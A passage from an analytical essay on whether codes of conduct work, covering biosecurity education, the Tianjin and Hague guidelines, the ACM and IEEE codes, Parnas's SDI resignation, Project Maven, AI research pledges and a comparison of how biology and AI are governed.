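The seminars have limits. The participants were not a random sample, and they worked at universities rather than in companies or defence laboratories. Dando and Rappert changed their slides as they went along and challenged what people said, which makes it harder to compare one seminar with another. They also inferred much of what participants believed from the discussion instead of asking each person the same questions. Still, the ignorance they found was too widespread for their method to explain, and later work elsewhere supports the finding. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research in eight countries, including the United States, Kenya and Ukraine, that found little awareness of dual-use risks or the BWC. The seminar series eventually grew to 90 seminars in 13 countries, according to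 *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024).

It is less clear whether awareness has improved since. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Dando and colleagues at London Metropolitan University surveyed people who had organised biosecurity education projects over the previous two decades. They asked 21 questions and received 26 replies, according to the university's *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists, say experts* (2022). Millett and colleagues cite this survey for the conclusion that life scientists' knowledge had not improved significantly. But replies from 26 organisers cannot establish what millions of scientists know, and people who run courses have some interest in finding that more are needed.

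The survey is better evidence about the courses themselves. Shang, Mprah and colleagues (2022), in *Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, concluded that much of the necessary teaching material already existed but needed updating and translating, and that too few ethics specialists were involved. Shang and Dando (2022), in *Are there sufficient education resources to underpin effective implementation*, added that organisers had rarely evaluated their methods properly or repeated them elsewhere. Shang and Dando also acknowledged that the survey had missed some projects.

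Another survey from 2022 covered participants in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Only 41% understood the term "dual-use", and more than half said their universities did not teach the subject. iGEM requires teams to work safely and promotes responsible science, so its participants may well know more than most biology students.

### Awareness and conduct

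None of these studies measured whether a code changed what scientists did. A scientist can pass a test on the BWC and still work on a forbidden weapon, and Soviet weapons scientists presumably knew more about the dangers of their pathogens than Dando's audiences did.

The closest thing to evidence on conduct comes from Switzerland. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions with scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. One had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse. These are examples of the conduct a code should encourage. But only one of the institutes had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour, so the examples provide little evidence about whether guidelines work.

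Conduct is hard to study partly because scientists seldom see anything they ought to report. Suppose a country has 10,000 biologists, one in 1,000 comes across something suspicious each year, and 20% of those report it. That makes an average of two reports a year. A code that doubled the reporting rate would raise the average to four. But even without the code, there would be four or more reports in about one year in seven by chance, so researchers would need many years of records to detect even a doubling. They would also need access to reports that institutions usually keep confidential.

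### The Tianjin guidelines

The most widely supported text for biologists began with a proposal from China and Pakistan. In 2016 the two governments gave the BWC's members a model code written at Tianjin University, and they followed it up in 2018. In 2021 the university revised the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. The US State Department paid for the centre's part, according to the centre's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

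The result, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, is a set of principles that institutions can build into their own codes. China circulated the text at the United Nations in Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Its ten principles, in summary, are:

1. **Ethical standards:** use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
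2. **Laws and norms:** know and obey the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. **Responsible conduct:** work with integrity and remember that research may have military uses.
4. **Research participants:** protect the welfare of human and non-human subjects.
5. **Research management:** consider security risks at every stage of a project.
6. **Education:** train scientists regularly in ethics and the relevant rules.
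7. **Publication:** balance the benefits of sharing results against the possible harm.
8. **Public engagement:** explain both the benefits and the risks of biology.
9. **Institutions:** monitor and reduce the risk of misuse.
10. **International cooperation:** share good practice and help to respond to threats.

No principle requires scientists to report a suspected weapons programme, although the academies' 2005 statement and the Dutch code both included a duty to report. The principles also don't explicitly require scientists to refuse harmful work, though obeying the second would rule out helping to make a biological weapon. The guidelines are therefore weaker for verification than the earlier texts. Their weakness may have made agreement easier, since the drafters were in close touch with both the American and Chinese governments.

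The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021. According to its announcement, *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, one of its committees reviewed the text and its steering committee approved it, so the endorsement does not mean that 140 academies each adopted the guidelines. The partnership and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology have sent the guidelines to their members, but this does not amount to adoption, and neither organisation's announcement requires a laboratory to change its rules.

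Supporters asked the BWC's members to endorse the guidelines at their 2022 review conference. In August 2026, during talks on strengthening the treaty, the members were still arguing over whether and how to mention them. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines, even though it had helped to pay for them. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them instead of "acknowledge" them. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events reports these positions but gives no reason for the American one, and its later reports from the session do not mention an agreement.

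None of the three verbs would oblige a scientist to do anything. Endorsement could still matter, because a ministry or university would find it easier to justify spending money on guidelines its government had formally supported.

### The Hague guidelines for chemists

The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists had that kind of official support from the start, because the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, commissioned them in 2015. Like the Tianjin text, they are a starting point for other codes. The InterAcademy Partnership reports that major chemistry associations took them up over the following years and included them in professional training, and it credits the OPCW's backing for part of this success.

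The comparison probably overstates the success of the Hague guidelines a little, since the partnership was using them to argue that the BWC should endorse Tianjin. That success also consists of wider use in training, which is not evidence that chemists behave differently. But the OPCW has staff who can promote the guidelines every year and inspectors who could follow up a chemist's report, while the BWC has only a small support unit. Endorsing the Tianjin guidelines would not by itself give biologists either advantage.

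### Funding, training and employment

A code may have more effect if scientists must follow it to get something they want. The Dutch funders tried a mild version of this by asking grant applicants to refer to the code. Applicants could comply by adding a sentence to a form, and there is no evidence that this changed any experiments. A stronger version would make funding depend on an independent review of the project's risks, as the American government now does for some pathogen research. This would still bind only scientists who need the funder's money.

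Dando and Whitby (2021), in *Towards Mandatory Education in Support of Biosecurity Codes of Conduct*, argue for compulsory teaching, because scientists cannot follow a code they have never heard of. Governments have spent little on such teaching. Millett and colleagues examined 311 biological security projects, worth more than $1.6 billion, that members of an international partnership funded between 2017 and 2022. Only seven had the stated main aim of educating students or young professionals about misuse, and together they cost less than $4 million, or about 0.25% of the total.

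Training could also make a code part of routine work. The Royal Society, as quoted by Dando and Rappert, thought a code would be more valuable if scientists had to consult it before starting new work and at key stages afterwards. Laboratories already handle safety rules this way. The comparison is imperfect because, as Stemerding and colleagues point out, safety rules protect the researchers themselves, whereas rules against misuse mostly protect other people and can restrict researchers' freedom.

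Employers have the most direct control, since they can discipline staff who break their rules. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, has issued a code on dual-use research for its staff. Such a code is especially relevant to a defence laboratory, where permitted work most closely resembles weapons work. But the employer also decides what the code means and who has broken it. If the laboratory's managers were running the forbidden programme, employees who followed a rule to report misuse would have to report it to those same managers.

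## How have codes of conduct worked in computing?

Joy wanted scientists to refuse forbidden work and to report it. The main code for computing professionals already includes both duties, while the most widely supported guidelines in biology leave out reporting, so computing is a better test of his proposal.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society with about 100,000 members, issued guidelines in 1966 and a code of conduct in 1972, then revised the code in 1992 and 2018. The 1992 version replaced detailed rules with broad principles. According to *Making a Positive Impact* (2016), the code's main purpose also shifted that year from monitoring members' behaviour to educating them.

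Under the current code, members have an "additional obligation" to report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, ACM (2018) accepts that "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", but warns that careless reports can also do harm. Members should normally protect an employer's secrets, but they may disclose evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, though only to "appropriate authorities", whom ACM does not name.

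The code also supports refusing an assignment, since a professional's own ethical judgment should be the "final guide" to whether she takes it on. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. This rule comes close to relinquishment, and it could apply to most advanced AI models.

The rule on harm is less demanding than it first appears. During the last revision, some people objected that "avoid harm" was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are meant to cause harm. In response, the drafters changed the guidance to require people who build such systems to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified", as they explain in *ACM Code of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM). A missile engineer and a pacifist could both accept that wording, so it gives an employee little help in deciding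 whether a weapons project violates the code.

The drafters also preferred "should" to "must", because principles can conflict and a professional may have to choose between them. Their third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. One of those three required professionals to always support the public good, and the final version softened that requirement.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a larger society that includes many computer engineers, has a shorter code. IEEE members agree to put public safety first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

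### Complaints and penalties

ACM accepts complaints about its own members. Under the procedure it was using in 2022, a case went through up to four stages:

1. Someone files a complaint, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation.
2. The chair of ACM's ethics committee decides whether to pursue it. The chair can decline, for example because another organisation has a greater interest in the dispute.
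3. ACM staff or committee members interview the people involved and read their documents. The chair then decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty.
4. A member who disputes the penalty can have a hearing before ACM's governing council, which needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members to impose one.

Penalties for violating ACM's code range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and ACM can also ban people from its conferences and publications. Before 2018, expulsion was the only penalty listed in the code. A separate ACM committee now hears appeals.

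This procedure could deal with plagiarism or harassment at a conference, but it is poorly suited to investigating a secret research programme. ACM cannot enter a company's offices or compel its staff to testify. Evidence of a hidden project may take years to emerge, and by then a complaint would need the chair's permission to go ahead.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well the system works, because ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it can. It may treat a participant's breach of confidentiality as another violation of the code. Some people think ACM should disclose more of its findings, according to Communications of the ACM. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot". He told Xconomy (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018) that ACM now preferred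 to talk problems through with people.

IEEE can also suspend or expel members (IEEE, *Member Conduct Committee*). IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) made one case public, in which IEEE suspended a member for five years under the part of the code about how members treat other people. But IEEE's reporting line accepts only reports about IEEE's own activities, and IEEE advises members with concerns about their employers to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers". An engineer who discovers a danger at work therefore cannot use the line to report it to IEEE, even though IEEE's code requires the engineer to disclose it.

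IEEE used to do more to support engineers in disputes with their employers. Walter Elden, an engineer who campaigned on the issue, recounts this history in ETHW's *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*. In the 1970s IEEE filed a court brief in support of three engineers who were suing BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. It also backed Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after raising a problem with New York City's police dispatch system. In the 1990s its ethics committee ran a hotline. From 1997 IEEE closed these programmes, and it later barred the committee from giving ethics advice or taking sides in disputes with employers. By Elden's account, the board reversed this policy in November 2017 after he and other veteran members lobbied for the change.

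Expulsion from either society would do little harm to most programmers, because they do not need a licence to write software. An academic might suffer if ACM banned her from its conferences, where many computer scientists publish their best work, but a company engineer could keep working as before. Most of the world's programmers never joined ACM.

Attempts to license software engineers have mostly failed in the United States. ACM opposed licensing in 1999, calling it premature. A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by the time the examiners announced they would discontinue it. Chinmayi Sharma's proposed oath for AI engineers would come with compulsory licensing. Licensing would give the profession a meaningful penalty, but it would also require a legislature to decide who counts as an AI engineer.

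### An experiment with the ACM code

A code without penalties could still work by changing how people think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

They asked each participant to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

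The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

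The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than this suggests, partly because it was small. In the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others. With so few people, that gap of 12.5 percentage points is consistent with a true effect of up to about 31 points, or with a small effect in the opposite direction, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

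The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific reminder with a general one. It measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job after a brief look at ACM's code. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had one. The experiment therefore shows little about a code that people have studied for years and expect their colleagues to follow.

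Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which a code reduced unethical choices, and two in which it had no significant effect. They noticed that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software. They suggest teaching with real scandals, though students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

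The closest later test is *The influence of ethical principles and policy awareness priming*, by Richards, Khan and colleagues. They gave 260 university students pairs of scenarios, one that broke the university's rules on computer use and one that did not. Some students first read about the rules, some read about the ethical principles behind them, and some read neither. Students could generally tell the two kinds of scenario apart, but the reading did not make them better at spotting violations. The study concerned people who use computers rather than people who build software, so it was not a repeat of the 2018 experiment, but it supports the view that a brief reminder achieves little. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) draws a similar lesson from the 2018 result, arguing that engineers need to deliberate about ethics as they work instead of consulting a list of values.

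### What programmers expect of each other

Programmers have more occasions to use a code of conduct than biologists do. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 217 people who worked in software. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 68 said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey defined unethical software broadly, to include poor accessibility and excessive data collection, so few of these cases would have resembled the dangers that worried Joy. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel, not a random sample.

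Many young programmers give ethics a low priority when they look for work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. On average, they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six factors in choosing a job. One respondent, worried about becoming homeless, was willing to take an internship "from Satan". Others argued that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else. Nearly all had been taught some ethics, so ignorance of the subject does not explain these answers.

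The same survey offers some support for Michael Davis's argument that a code works by changing what professionals expect of one another. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 30% were concerned about the military using their work, but on average they thought only 17% of people in their field were. The difference was larger for privacy. About 22% felt strongly about working for a company that invades people's privacy, and they guessed that 1% of the field did.

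If programmers underestimate their colleagues' scruples, some will go along with work they would refuse if they knew how many others objected. A code that people publicly supported could correct that mistake. But the sample was small and self-selected, and people who answer a survey like this may care more about ethics than their classmates. If so, their guesses about the field could be more accurate than they appear.

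### Parnas and missile defence

Computing's best-known individual refusal took place in June 1985, when David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from a US government panel that paid him $1,000 a day. The panel dealt with the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that President Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1983. Parnas had long advised the US Navy and did not object to military work.

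He enclosed eight short papers explaining why nobody could ever trust the software. Programmers would have to write it without knowing exactly what weapons and decoys it would face. They could not test it under realistic conditions, and a nuclear war would be over before they could correct any errors. The magazine *American Scientist* published the papers that autumn.

Parnas later wrote that most of the scientists he spoke to agreed with his technical conclusions but kept taking the programme's money. Some told him that the government would spend it anyway, so they might as well use it for good research. But thousands of academics, many of them physicists, pledged to refuse the programme's funding.

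The panel continued without Parnas and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers chose a less centralised system. It also criticised the government for leaving software until late in its planning. Parnas had more influence on the public debate. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant chance that the shield would fail catastrophically on first use. The programme ran until 1993 and cost about $30 billion, but the government never built the shield. The end of the Cold War and the cost probably had more to do with that than Parnas's resignation.

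Parnas was well placed to refuse, because he kept his professorship and lost only a consulting fee. He also had no secret to expose, since the government had announced the project. He added an expert's judgment that it would not work. But verifying relinquishment requires an insider to reveal work that the public does not know about.

### Project Maven

In March 2018, Gizmodo reported that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Some employees had already raised concerns internally. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

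According to Bloomberg, nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed the feature. This was the kind of refusal Davis had in mind, because if a manager had replaced one of the nine, the other eight would still have refused.

In June Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019, and published the pledge on weapons that it dropped in 2025. Within three months, the protest had changed what the company did. Gotterbarn took the protest as a sign that computing professionals were thinking about their effect on society. But the letter appealed to Google's own motto, "Don't Be Evil", not to the ACM or IEEE code.

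The protest kept Google out of Maven, but other companies did the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main supplier of Maven's software. The Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to about $1.3 billion in 2025. Google's original contract had been worth perhaps $15 million, although its managers had hoped for much more.

Power inside Google later shifted toward management. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people. It had not fired the signatories of the 2018 letter, when AI engineers were hard to hire and the company was anxious not to lose them. The sit-ins also disrupted the office in a way that the letter had not.

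### Principles for AI research

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. More than 5,000 people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI.

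One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles addresses Joy's greatest fear by calling for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Another is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Neither requires anyone to stop any work, and none of the 23 includes a duty to report. Nobody checks whether signatories follow the principles, and checking would be hard because a company can always argue that its own controls are strict.

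A pledge that the same institute organised in 2018 was more specific. Its signatories promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. DeepMind signed as an organisation. An employee could have cited that promise as grounds for refusing an assignment, but the pledge created no body to receive complaints.

People can sign a public letter without giving anything up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, though he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

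The institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far smarter than humans, until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

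Signatories of the 2025 statement supported a ban but did not promise to refuse any work. An engineer could sign it and keep training more capable models without breaking her word. Neither this statement nor the 2015 statement on gene-edited children established who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

Conference rules have more force because researchers want to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to describe the broader impact of their work. It now has a code of ethics, and authors must submit a checklist with every paper that states whether they have followed the code. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, and the organisers can then ask for changes or, in rare cases, reject the paper.

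The NeurIPS code rules out research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Like the ban on biological weapons, this rule depends on purpose. A paper on recognising vehicles from the air would probably pass, whatever its sponsor meant to do with the method. Reviewers see only what is submitted, and the rules do not cover work that a company keeps private. A strict conference might even encourage researchers to publish less about their most dangerous results.

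### Refusals at AI companies

Several people have left AI companies since 2024 over safety concerns or military work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal helped expose the agreements but did not slow the research he was worried about.

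Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not allege any particular violation for an inspector to investigate.

The same month, Anthropic itself refused a demand from the Pentagon and would not let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse as well. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same uses, but critics doubted this. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying the company had not deliberated enough about those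 limits.

Anthropic refused, and another company, the "colleague" in Davis's terms, agreed. The employees tried to prevent this with their letter, which was meant to change what each company expected the others to do, but the signers did not control the decision. None of these refusals seems to have relied on the ACM or IEEE code.

### Computing and biology compared

Biologists' moratoria have held better than anything comparable in AI. The two fields differ in several ways that help to explain this.

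| | Biology | Computing, especially AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Funders** | Public agencies pay for much of the riskiest research and can attach conditions | Companies pay for the most advanced work themselves |
| **Licences** | Researchers mostly need none, but doctors do, and some countries license work with dangerous pathogens | Nobody needs one to write software or train a model |
| **Publication** | Academics publish to gain credit, which exposes violations | Leading companies keep many of their methods secret |
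| **Employers** | Often universities, where senior staff have secure posts | A few companies, which pay partly in shares and can dismiss staff |
| **Acting alone** | A scientist may lose a discovery to a rival | An employee may lose a job, and a company may lose a contract to a competitor |

Funding is probably the most important difference between biology and AI. Biologists who ignored the rules that followed the recombinant DNA moratorium could lose their public grants. An AI researcher who ignores the Asilomar AI Principles has no comparable funder to lose. Her employer decides whether to reward her, and it may want the work done. Biology's advantage shrinks when companies take over the work with private money, as embryo-editing firms have done.

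Most biologists, like most people in computing, have no licence to lose, so licensing matters less than it may seem. But a Chinese court could convict He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally because he had moved from research into medicine, which requires a licence. Training a dangerous AI model would require a licence only if a new law imposed that requirement.

Refusal should be more effective in AI than in the work Joy feared, which a single person could do, because the largest training runs need big teams and expensive equipment. The top AI companies have an estimated 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a code to reach all of them. But if one in twenty refused to work on a project, the same share as signed the Maven letter at Google, 4,750 would remain. Refusal would have to be far more common, or concentrated among the few people whom a company could not replace.

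AI systems may also do the work that people refuse. Programmers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, and guide them with files of written instructions. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 of these files from public software projects and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. The statements mostly concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. They focused mainly on the people developing the software, not the public it might affect. Developers could instruct an agent to refuse certain work or to alert someone outside the project, but the company running a forbidden project would usually control those instructions and could delete them.
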